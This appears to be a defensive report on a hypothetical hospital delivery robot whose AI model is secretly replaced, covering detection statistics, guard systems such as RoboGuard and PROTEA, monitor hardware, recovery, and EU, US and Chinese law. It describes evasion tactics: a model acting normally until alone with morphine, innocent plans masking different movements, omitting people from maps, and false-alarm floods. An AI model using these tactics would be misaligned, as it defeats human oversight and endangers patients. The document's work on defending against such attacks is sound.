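The number of observations needed depends on how much the two models differ. If the approved model chooses action a with probability p(a) and the replacement chooses it with probability q(a), a common measure of the difference is D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), in units called nats. Suppose 2117 can use either of two lifts. If the approved model takes the left lift half the time and the replacement takes it 65% of the time, D is about 0.047 nats.

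If the rate of false alarms is fixed, the chance that the best possible test misses such a difference falls roughly as e^(−nD), where n is the number of independent observations and D is the difference in nats. This is Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics. Reducing the chance of a miss to one in a million takes about ln(1,000,000)/D observations. For a difference of 0.05 nats, that is 13.8/0.05, or about 276. At one lift journey per delivery and 50 deliveries a day, the hospital would have enough evidence in six days.

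This figure is optimistic because it assumes the best possible test, which requires knowing how the replacement model behaves, and the hospital would not know that. It also assumes that the observations are independent, but a hundred camera images from one trip down a corridor provide little more evidence than one.

An attacker can also make the difference smaller. If the replacement copies the approved model on nine journeys out of ten and follows its own preference on the tenth, it takes the left lift 51.5% of the time. D falls to about 0.00045 nats, and the hospital needs about 31,000 observations, or about 20 months of deliveries. If the replacement behaves exactly like the original until it is alone with a box of morphine, D is zero on every earlier journey, and data from those journeys cannot reveal the replacement, however much the hospital collects.

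Such a replacement would not be hard to build, because a second model could run alongside the approved one and take over only in circumstances the attacker chooses.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how a dishonest cloud provider could evade these tests. When the provider used a compressed model for only 20% of requests, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model its name did not help, because a system prompt could tell it to give a different one. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method then available could reliably catch a determined provider, and that protected hardware was the most promising alternative.

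Legitimate hardware and software changes can also alter a model's outputs. Cai and colleagues ran two models with random sampling turned off, and the answers from cloud services still never exactly matched those from the researchers' own computers, probably because the hardware and software differed. Chauvin and colleagues also list new GPUs and software versions among the changes that can affect outputs, so the hospital would need new reference samples after many routine upgrades.

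A hospital could hide its tests among real deliveries to make them harder to recognise. But if it tested all 5,000 robots every night and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, it would wrongly suspect about 250 a night.

### A simple controller that can take over

Limiting what a robot does does not require knowing which model controls it. Engineers can rarely prove that a complicated controller is safe, so the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, adds a simple controller that can be tested thoroughly and a switch between the two. The complicated controller stays in charge only while the simple one could still take over and keep the machine safe.

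In robot 2117, the operating model would be the complicated controller, and the simple one might only brake. The stopping distance is d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is the robot's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act (including the wait for the next check) and a is the deceleration. At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 0.7 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to take over before the robot comes within 0.7 metres of a wall, whatever command the model sends. At 2 metres per second the distance is 2.4 metres, and the margin would have to be larger if a person were walking towards the robot.

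The safety envelope is simpler because it only checks each command against fixed limits. It prevents dangerous speeds, and its position limits can also prevent some thefts. If robots carrying controlled drugs could not enter the loading bay, the replacement model could not take the morphine there, even if nobody had noticed the replacement.

That rule works only if sensors outside the model's control report where the robot is and what it is carrying. The attacker could also have the robot leave the box in a permitted corridor for someone to collect. A collision is easy to define by position and speed, but a theft can consist entirely of movements that would be normal on another errand.

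### Guards that read the plan

Some guards use a second language model to judge whether a planned action is dangerous in its setting. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built one called RoboGuard (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025). Engineers give it general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and a list of the robot's commands. While the robot works, the guard's language model uses the rules and a map of nearby objects and areas to write precise conditions, such as that the robot must never drive to the person on the map, or that it must leave the doorway if it goes there. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against these conditions and overrides the plan if it breaks one.

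The team tested RoboGuard against jailbreaks that asked for seven kinds of harm, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. They ran 210 trials of each attack in simulation. The strongest jailbreak succeeded 92.3% of the time without the guard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could see the guard's internal workings and adapt the attack to the guard, it succeeded 5.2% of the time. The guard blocked none of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests, which had all succeeded without it.

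In one set of trials, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the language model worked through each rule in writing, compared with 12.8% when it produced the conditions directly.

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) addresses harmful plans whose individual steps look harmless. In one example, a robot puts medicine in a box and later throws the box away. PROTEA first removes irrelevant objects from the scene description. A language model then checks each action in turn, using a record of the earlier actions and their effects, and stops the robot if it finds a harmful one.

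The researchers tested PROTEA on household plans from a simulator, some of them with harmful steps added. In the hardest plans, at least five ordinary steps separated the harmful steps. They compared it with a simpler method that showed the judge the whole plan at once. In the table, precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans the judge flagged.

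| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

PROTEA made these three judges worse, mostly because they flagged harmless steps, such as walking towards a bin. It helped three others that had missed many harmful plans. With the simpler method, Phi-4 caught only 50.7% of these plans, Mixtral-8x22B 53.2% and LLaMA3.3-70B 78.7%. All the judges were worst at detecting the loss of important items, such as keys and wallets, so they may also be poor at detecting the loss of medicines in a hospital. Newer models might do better.

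### When the model itself is hostile

RoboGuard checks any plan it receives, so replacing the planner would not be enough to defeat it. PROTEA also suits an attack like MuTRAP, in which the corrupted planner writes its harmful steps into the plan. But both guards depend on assumptions that a disembodiment attack could break:

- *The plan describes what the robot will do.* This is reasonable if the model selects from prepared skills and other software carries them out. A VLA outputs movements directly, so a hostile one could supply an innocent plan and then move the arm differently. Ravichandran and colleagues say that VLAs need guards of their own.
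- *The description of the scene is accurate.* When the team told their robot to find a person and collide with them, RoboGuard had no reason to object until the person appeared on its map. If the replaced model also interprets the camera images, it can leave people off the map.
- *The judge is trustworthy.* In the RoboGuard tests, both the planner and the guard used GPT-4o. An attacker who replaced the model behind that name at the cloud provider could have controlled both.

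The hospital could reduce these problems by running the guard on a different model from a different supplier and giving it its own camera. The guard would have to check movements as well as plans, which again requires limits on speed, force and position.

### Nine false alarms a day

A monitor that checks a robot ten times a second makes 864,000 checks a day. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the monitor wrongly stops the robot about nine times a day. Across 5,000 robots, that is 43,200 false stops a day. If hospital staff needed five minutes to clear each one, they would spend 3,600 hours a day on false stops.

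To limit false stops to one per robot per month, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 26 million checks. Requiring three alarms in a row before stopping the robot would reduce false stops caused by random errors, but it would delay each stop by a fraction of a second. It would help much less with a shiny floor, which could cause false alarms for as long as the robot was on it.

Checking whole plans instead of movements requires fewer checks, but most alarms could still be false. If each robot made 50 deliveries a day, the fleet would produce 250,000 plans a day. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless plans (a hypothetical rate) would raise about 2,500 false alarms. Even if ten plans were harmful and the judge caught them all, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. PROTEA's precision would probably be lower in a hospital than in its tests, because harmful plans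 would be much rarer there than in its test data.

An attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* tested the effect of fake warnings picked up by a robot's microphone, perhaps from a cheap hidden speaker. It gave four models simulated household tasks and added short phrases such as "robot must stop immediately" to the transcript of what the robot had heard. With the five most effective phrases and no defence, the models stopped in 67.6% of trials on average. Combining different warnings worked better than repeating one. Gemini-3-Flash stopped 80.0% of the time when the same phrase appeared three times and 98.3% when three different phrases appeared.

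The study then tested instructions meant to make the models more sceptical. Requiring several warnings within five seconds reduced the average to 9.1%. Telling the models to distrust all audio reduced it to 11.7%, but all four then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One of them, Qwen3-VL, mostly stopped freezing but paused its task to acknowledge the false warning, so the attack still disrupted it in 98% of trials.

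These results come from a simulation with generated images, and they concern the model that controls the robot rather than a separate monitor. But a monitor that used a language model and the same microphone would probably have the same weakness. An attacker might trigger false alarms for a week so that staff switched the monitor off, and then replace the model. The study recommends against relying on the language model alone to decide whether a spoken warning is genuine. An emergency stop button and a bumper that cuts the power do not have this weakness, because sound cannot trigger them.

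### Why the monitor needs its own processor and keys

If the monitor runs on the same computer as the operating model, an attacker who can replace the model can probably switch off the monitor too. It is safer to run the monitor on a small separate processor between the computer and the motors, so that every command has to pass through it. The processor also needs its own sensors for the most important measurements, such as wheel speed and the distance to obstacles. Otherwise the attacker could send it false readings, as Stuxnet did to the software at Natanz.

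The monitor's software should have a different signing key from the model's. If one key signed both, whoever stole it could install a hostile model and a monitor that permitted everything. The Triton malware showed that attackers will target a safety system they can reach over a network. A monitor that checks only speed, force and position should rarely need changing, so the hospital could require a technician to install each update by cable.

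Running the monitor on a separate processor makes it harder to use a sophisticated one. A small chip can check speed against a limit, but it cannot run the language models that RoboGuard and PROTEA need. Popular Science reports that Nvidia is working on specialised chips that could interpret a humanoid's surroundings and signal it to stop in unsafe conditions. Until such chips are common, it seems best to enforce fixed limits on the small processor and treat the language-model guard as an extra layer that an attacker may be able to disable.

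### Stopping safely

A wheeled robot can usually stop where it is, although it might block a fire door or leave blood samples to get warm. A walking robot needs its motors to stay upright, so it falls if a monitor cuts the power mid-step. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Popular Science. The magazine also reports that the German manufacturer Neura Robotics is designing humanoids to collapse onto themselves if a joint breaks and they lose their balance, which should be less dangerous than toppling onto somebody.

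A walking robot therefore needs a trusted controller that can keep its balance long enough to crouch or sit down. This is the Simplex design, but the simple controller has a much harder job. In a robot like Figure's, where a learned network handles balance, an attacker who replaced every layer of the model would replace that network too. The manufacturer would have to keep a separate balance controller where the attacker could not change it.

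Cutting the power to a robot arm can also be dangerous. An arm without joint brakes drops its load, and one with brakes may hold a trapped hand in place. The right response depends on what the robot is doing, so the monitor needs several options, such as slowing the robot or having it put down its load before cutting the power.

*A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* (Giaretta, 2026) sets out rules for deciding when a compromised robot can keep operating instead of stopping completely. The robot treats a part as compromised when the estimated probability that an attacker controls it passes a threshold, which is lower for essential parts. In one example, a robot with eight cameras and four arms keeps operating after losing two cameras and an arm, none of them essential. If it loses the essential camera, it assigns that camera's role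 to another one.

The lower threshold is sensible, but it also causes more false alarms about the parts whose loss is most disruptive. The paper is theoretical and assumes that any repair takes effect before the robot's next control cycle. A large VLA takes a minute or two to load, so a hostile model can't be replaced with a good one that quickly. A simpler controller has to keep the robot safe while the new model loads.

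### Returning to a known good model

A robot can recover fastest if it carries a protected copy of the approved model, which it can read back in about half a minute. Sending the 14 GB file to all 5,000 robots over a shared 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than 15 hours. The protected copy has to be on storage that the robot's ordinary software cannot write to, or the attacker will replace it too.

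Copying the weights back is only part of the work. For robot 2117, a full recovery might go like this:

1. The monitor brings the robot to a safe position, and the doors, lifts and medicine store stop accepting its credentials.
2. A technician copies the suspect weights, settings and logs, which investigators will need.
3. The hospital closes the route that the attacker used, and corrects the fleet console's record if the attacker changed it.
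4. The robot restarts from its root of trust and restores its firmware, software and settings along with the weights.
5. The hospital replaces any keys or passwords that the attacker could have read.
6. The robot passes attestation and some supervised test deliveries before it gets its access back.

Rollback protection can interfere with the fourth step. If the protected copy is version 11 and the robot's counter already requires version 12, the robot will reject its own backup. The manufacturer should therefore raise the counter only after robots have updated their protected copies.

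A hostile model might also block the order to recover. Some designs for small connected devices address this with an authenticated watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts the device in recovery mode unless it regularly receives a signed message from the owner's server. An attacker who controls the robot cannot forge the message, and cutting the network connection lets the timer run out. The robot would have to reach a safe position before restarting. With a one-hour timer, a longer network failure would put all 5,000 robots out of service, but a one-day timer would let an attacker who blocked the messages keep control for up to a day.

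## Who may decide which model a robot runs, and what does the law require?

If robot 2117 accepted models only from its manufacturer, it would reject an attacker's model, but it would also reject a model the hospital had trained on its own corridors, a repairer's replacement copy and a researcher's test version. People who agree that a robot should run only authorised models may still disagree about who should authorise them.

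### Who should hold the key?

Security engineers have good reasons to favour letting only the manufacturer change a robot's model. Few hospitals employ anyone who can evaluate a model with 7 billion parameters, and an attacker with the owner's password could use any menu that lets the owner install one. If a robot running a home-made model breaks a patient's wrist, people may blame the manufacturer because its name is on the robot.

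Advocates of a right to repair reply that manufacturers can use such locks against their own customers. In 2023, the Polish security research group Dragon Sector reported that trains made by Newag contained software that stopped them from running after they had been in a competitor's workshop. Newag denied adding any such software. A manufacturer can also go out of business, which would leave nobody able to update the hospital's 5,000 robots. Outside researchers found the Unitree flaws, so flaws may last longer in robots that such researchers cannot inspect.

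Buyers who distrust a foreign vendor worry that it could sign and send a replacement model, perhaps on a government's orders. In 2025, Makris and Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with an undocumented remote-access service. This may have been careless rather than deliberate, but the buyer's risk is much the same. Avoiding vendors from certain countries is a crude remedy because an attacker can also break into a domestic vendor.

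The engineers' argument shows that the robot needs a lock. It does not show that the manufacturer should hold the only key.

### Shared keys, switches and notices

Some phones already let owners use their own keys. The owner of a Google Pixel can install a different operating system and lock the phone again so that it accepts only that system. A robot could accept models signed by the hospital in the same way, but much depends on how it combines the two keys. Take the earlier invented figure of a 1% chance per year that someone steals a given key, again with independent thefts:

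- If either key is enough, an attacker obtains a usable key about one year in 50. The hospital can install its own model, and the manufacturer can still install one that the hospital doesn't want.
- If the robot requires both, an attacker obtains them about one year in 10,000. Each side can veto the other, so the manufacturer cannot force an update and the hospital cannot run its own model.

Requiring both would suit a hospital that mainly wants protection from attackers and unwanted updates, but a research laboratory would probably prefer the first rule. Under the second rule, nobody could sign anything if the manufacturer went bankrupt. The two sides could prepare for this by leaving a copy of the manufacturer's key with a third party.

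A physical switch is another compromise. Early Chromebooks had one that let the owner run other software, and using it erased the laptop's data. A robot could erase its certificates for the lifts and the medicine store when someone turned the switch. The owner could then run any model, but the robot would have to regain its access, and a thief would get a robot without most of its permissions. The radio tag that opens the ward doors would still work, so the hospital would have to cancel it separately. Approved updates would not need the switch, so staff would not be tempted to leave it in the wrong position, as the staff at Petro Rabigh did with theirs.

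The robot could also show people which model it is running. A Pixel phone displays a warning when it starts with an operating system its owner installed. On 2117, a light could be green for a model that both the manufacturer and the hospital had approved, and amber for any other. The security chip would have to control the light, because a replacement model could otherwise keep it green.

### The main rules

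Several European Union laws apply to robots like 2117. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers most machines with powered moving parts. The Cyber Resilience Act, *CRA regulation* (2024), covers products that connect to another device or a network. The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed its scope and dates. UN Regulations 155 and 156 cover road vehicles, and the standard ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots.

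| Rule | Closest covered machine | Must someone protect the weights? | Must someone record a change? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Robot 2117 | Yes, if its safety depends on them | Yes, for software installed on the robot | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Robot 2117 | Yes, subject to a risk assessment | Yes, but the user can opt out | 11 December 2027; incident reports from 11 September 2026 |
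| AI Act, Article 15 | A surgical robot with an AI safety function | Yes, in general terms | Yes, under Article 12 | 2 August 2028 |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | The hospital's ambulance | Yes, as part of the vehicle's software | Yes | In the EU, all new vehicles since July 2024 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | A robot arm in the hospital's laundry | As far as its safety depends on them | As far as the risk assessment calls for it | Voluntary |

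None of these rules settles who compensates an injured patient. That is a matter for liability law.

### When are weights "critical"?

Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot that lacks only the software for its intended job still counts as machinery. Legally, then, 2117 is a machine before anyone loads a model, and replacing the model does not make it a different machine.

Section 1.1.9 of the Regulation's Annex III, "Protection against corruption", requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and to protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Weights are clearly software or data, but the duty covers them only if they are critical. If 2117 relies on its model to avoid people, its weights are critical. If a separate circuit limits the robot's speed and force, the manufacturer could argue that it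 stays safe whatever the model does. Better safeguards outside the model may therefore weaken the manufacturer's duty to protect the weights.

That argument has limits, because Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". A hazard is any potential source of injury or damage to health. Putting the wrong medicine on a tray arguably qualifies, even if the robot moves slowly, but stealing linen does not.

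Another rule in the same section would cover more thefts. It forbids machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. It is unclear whether this applies to a VLA whose weights stay fixed between updates, since such a model produces new behaviour in new situations but does not change itself.

The duty to record changes is broader than the duty to protect because it is not limited to critical software. The machine has to collect evidence of any intervention in its installed software or configuration, legitimate or not. The manufacturer also has to make it possible to keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload. The log is only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, and the Regulation does not give the hospital's own investigators a right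 to it.

The machine must also be able to identify, at any time, the installed software that it needs to operate safely. This requirement resembles the visible notice, but section 1.1.9 doesn't require the machine to prove that what it displays is true. So the false version label on the hospital's fleet console might look compliant until someone checked it.

If the model runs on a policy server, it is not software "installed on" the robot, so the recording rule may not apply. The Regulation does require that a connection to a remote device not lead to a hazardous situation. The hospital could therefore be entitled to a robot that stays safe when someone replaces the server's model, but not to a record of the replacement.

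The Regulation both helps and hinders owners who want to install their own models. Automated machines must have a connection for diagnostic equipment, which helps repairers but also gives attackers a port they could try to exploit. The manufacturer must prevent operators from changing settings or rules where this could be hazardous, and "operator" includes anyone who adjusts, maintains or repairs the machine. A manufacturer could cite this requirement as a reason to lock out the hospital's technicians.

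An owner who changes a machine may also become legally responsible for it. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" in the course of their work takes on a manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. If the hospital installed a model that swung the arm much faster, so that the robot needed a new protective device and changes to its safety controls, the hospital would probably count as the manufacturer. A model that only chose different corridors would not meet the definition, and neither would an update that the manufacturer had planned, even a bad one.

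### Changes "not authorised by the user"

The Cyber Resilience Act is clearer about who must authorise a change. Products must protect stored data, programs and configuration against any modification "not authorised by the user", and must report corruption. For 2117, the user is most naturally the hospital. Read literally, the requirement protects the hospital from unauthorised changes by the manufacturer as well as by strangers, which right-to-repair advocates and wary buyers both want. The requirement applies "where applicable", based on a risk assessment, so a manufacturer has some room to argue about what it must do.

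The Act's rules on updates support this reading. Security updates may install automatically by default, but users must have a simple way to opt out or postpone them. Manufacturers must also separate security updates from new functions where this is technically feasible. This is fairly easy for a flaw in the Bluetooth software but harder for one in the model, because retraining the weights to fix one behaviour may change others.

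Products must also generally offer a way to return to their original state, which could work against security. For 2117, that might mean restoring a first model that mistakes glass doors for open ones. A manufacturer that uses rollback protection would have to reconcile it with this requirement, perhaps by restoring the original settings but keeping the current weights.

The Act also requires products to record changes to data and functions, but the user can turn the recording off. An attacker who took over the hospital's account might be able to turn it off too, unless the robot required a second approval.

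The Act covers policy servers better than the Machinery Regulation does. It treats remote processing as part of the product if the manufacturer designed the software, or is responsible for it, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The manufacturer's policy server would qualify, but a server on which the hospital runs a third party's model probably would not.

The main requirements do not apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later, so a fleet bought in 2026 would be exempt. The duty to report incidents covers older products too. A manufacturer that learns of a severe incident must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that notification. It must also inform affected users. An incident counts as severe if it could damage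 the product's ability to protect important data or functions, and replacing the model on 2117 surely would.

These reports could add to the very little public information about such attacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, must use them to write a report on trends every two years, with the first due by September 2028. But the deadline for reporting an incident runs only from when the manufacturer becomes aware of it, so a replacement that nobody notices will not be reported.

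Under the Act, importers must also tell the authorities if they have reason to believe that a product may pose a significant cybersecurity risk because of "non-technical risk factors". In EU policy, that term includes a foreign government's influence over a supplier. This reporting duty does not itself ban any country's robots.

### The AI Act after July 2026

The AI Act was due to apply its high-risk requirements to safety-related AI in machinery. These include Article 15, which requires a system to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. In July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery to a different list, so Article 15 no longer applies to it directly. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational safety in Europe, says machinery makers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

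The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until those requirements apply, robots like 2117 will be subject to the general rules on corruption and control systems, but not to any machinery rules written specifically for high-risk AI.

Even the new requirements may not cover a model that controls a delivery robot, because the 2026 regulation narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and automation or convenience alone is not enough. A VLA that controls a robot carrying linen would probably not qualify. A model like Gemini Robotics ER 2, which can stop the robot when someone comes too close, could qualify if the provider offers that as a safety feature.

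Article 15 will still apply directly to some medical devices, so the most relevant machine it covers is probably a surgical robot. It will apply to these products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a design by then can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may affect public hospitals.

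### Cars and factory arms

The rules for vehicles come closest to requiring a check of the weights. UN Regulation 156 defines software as digital data and instructions, which would include a driving model's weights. Manufacturers must record the software versions of approved systems with "integrity validation data", such as hash values, and protect the authenticity and integrity of updates. Regulation 155 also requires measures to detect attacks and help investigators analyse them. If the hospital's ambulance had an automated driving system, its manufacturer would need a record of the approved software, which could be compared with the installed version. No rule this specific covers the hospital's delivery robots, even though they work among patients.

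ISO 10218:2025 added cybersecurity to the standard for industrial robots, but only where it affects safety. The standard excludes healthcare and service robots, so it would apply to an arm that sorts sheets in the hospital's laundry but not to 2117. A buyer of an excluded robot can still write parts of the standard into the contract.

### Is it true that the rules omit weights?

The security company VicOne claims that neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the AI Act explicitly requires anyone to verify a model's weights. That is literally correct. The closest provision is Article 15 of the AI Act, which lists measures against "model poisoning", but it refers to pre-trained components used in training, not to a finished model file that someone swaps afterwards.

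The Cyber Resilience Act protects the weights because it covers stored data, programs and configuration, and a weights file is stored data on any reading. The Act does not name hashes or start-up checks, because it sets the required result and leaves the method open. VicOne also says that the AI Act classifies many robot deployments as high-risk, but this looks doubtful for machinery since the July 2026 changes.

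Broad wording can still apply as technology changes, but it leaves manufacturers to decide what "adequately protected" means. Technical standards usually provide the missing detail. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, describes the European standard EN 50742 as one way to meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. The standard is meant to keep outside interference from compromising a machine's control functions, especially its safety functions. A manufacturer that followed it might therefore protect the emergency stop better than the delivery model.

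### The United States and China

American rules also depend heavily on the type of machine. Since 2023, companies seeking approval for a connected medical device have had to show the Food and Drug Administration how they will keep it secure. This requirement would cover a surgical robot but not a hospital robot that only carries linen. For cars, a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bans certain connectivity and automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. The rule directly addresses the fear of foreign vendors, but it would not help anyone detect that an approved model had been replaced.

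US copyright law can also stop owners from changing their robot's model, because it generally forbids breaking a digital lock on software. Exemptions granted in October 2024 cover good-faith security research and the repair of vehicles, medical devices and consumer products, but not of most commercial machinery. A researcher testing 2117 would therefore have a better defence than a hospital that broke the lock to install its own model.

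China's mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, GB 44495 and GB 44496, resemble the two UN regulations. They have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. They don't cover indoor delivery robots either.

### Who pays when a replaced model injures someone?

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) asks whether the user, the robot's manufacturer or the model's developer should be held responsible when a robot injures someone. He points out that existing laws on product liability, warranties and consumer protection are untested in such cases. He was writing about robots that people had tricked. If an attacker replaces the model instead, the attacker and whoever left the robot vulnerable could also be responsible, but the injured person may never find the attacker.

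The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against a manufacturer. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and allows poor security to count as a defect. If a defect and an attacker together cause an injury, the attacker's part does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. For an injury caused by 2117, the likely results would be:

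- *The attacker used a secret key shared by every robot.* The manufacturer would probably be liable, because people can expect better security than that.
- *The manufacturer signed and delivered a corrupted update.* It would probably be liable here too, since the update was under its control.
- *A technician published the password to the hospital's console.* The robot may not have been defective, so the patient would have a better claim against the hospital under national negligence law.
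- *The hospital installed its own model.* If the change was substantial and outside the manufacturer's control, the hospital could be liable as if it had made the robot.

These are interpretations of the text, and courts may disagree. The Directive also covers only harm to individuals, such as injuries and damage to private property, so a hospital that lost a box of morphine would have to rely on its contract with the manufacturer.

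In these cases, a court must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. VicOne warns that a compliance assessment that ignored the model may be difficult to defend after an injury, which seems right. A patient with a plausible claim can also ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, including the robot's records of software changes. The manufacturer may have nothing to disclose if the model was on a server that kept no records.
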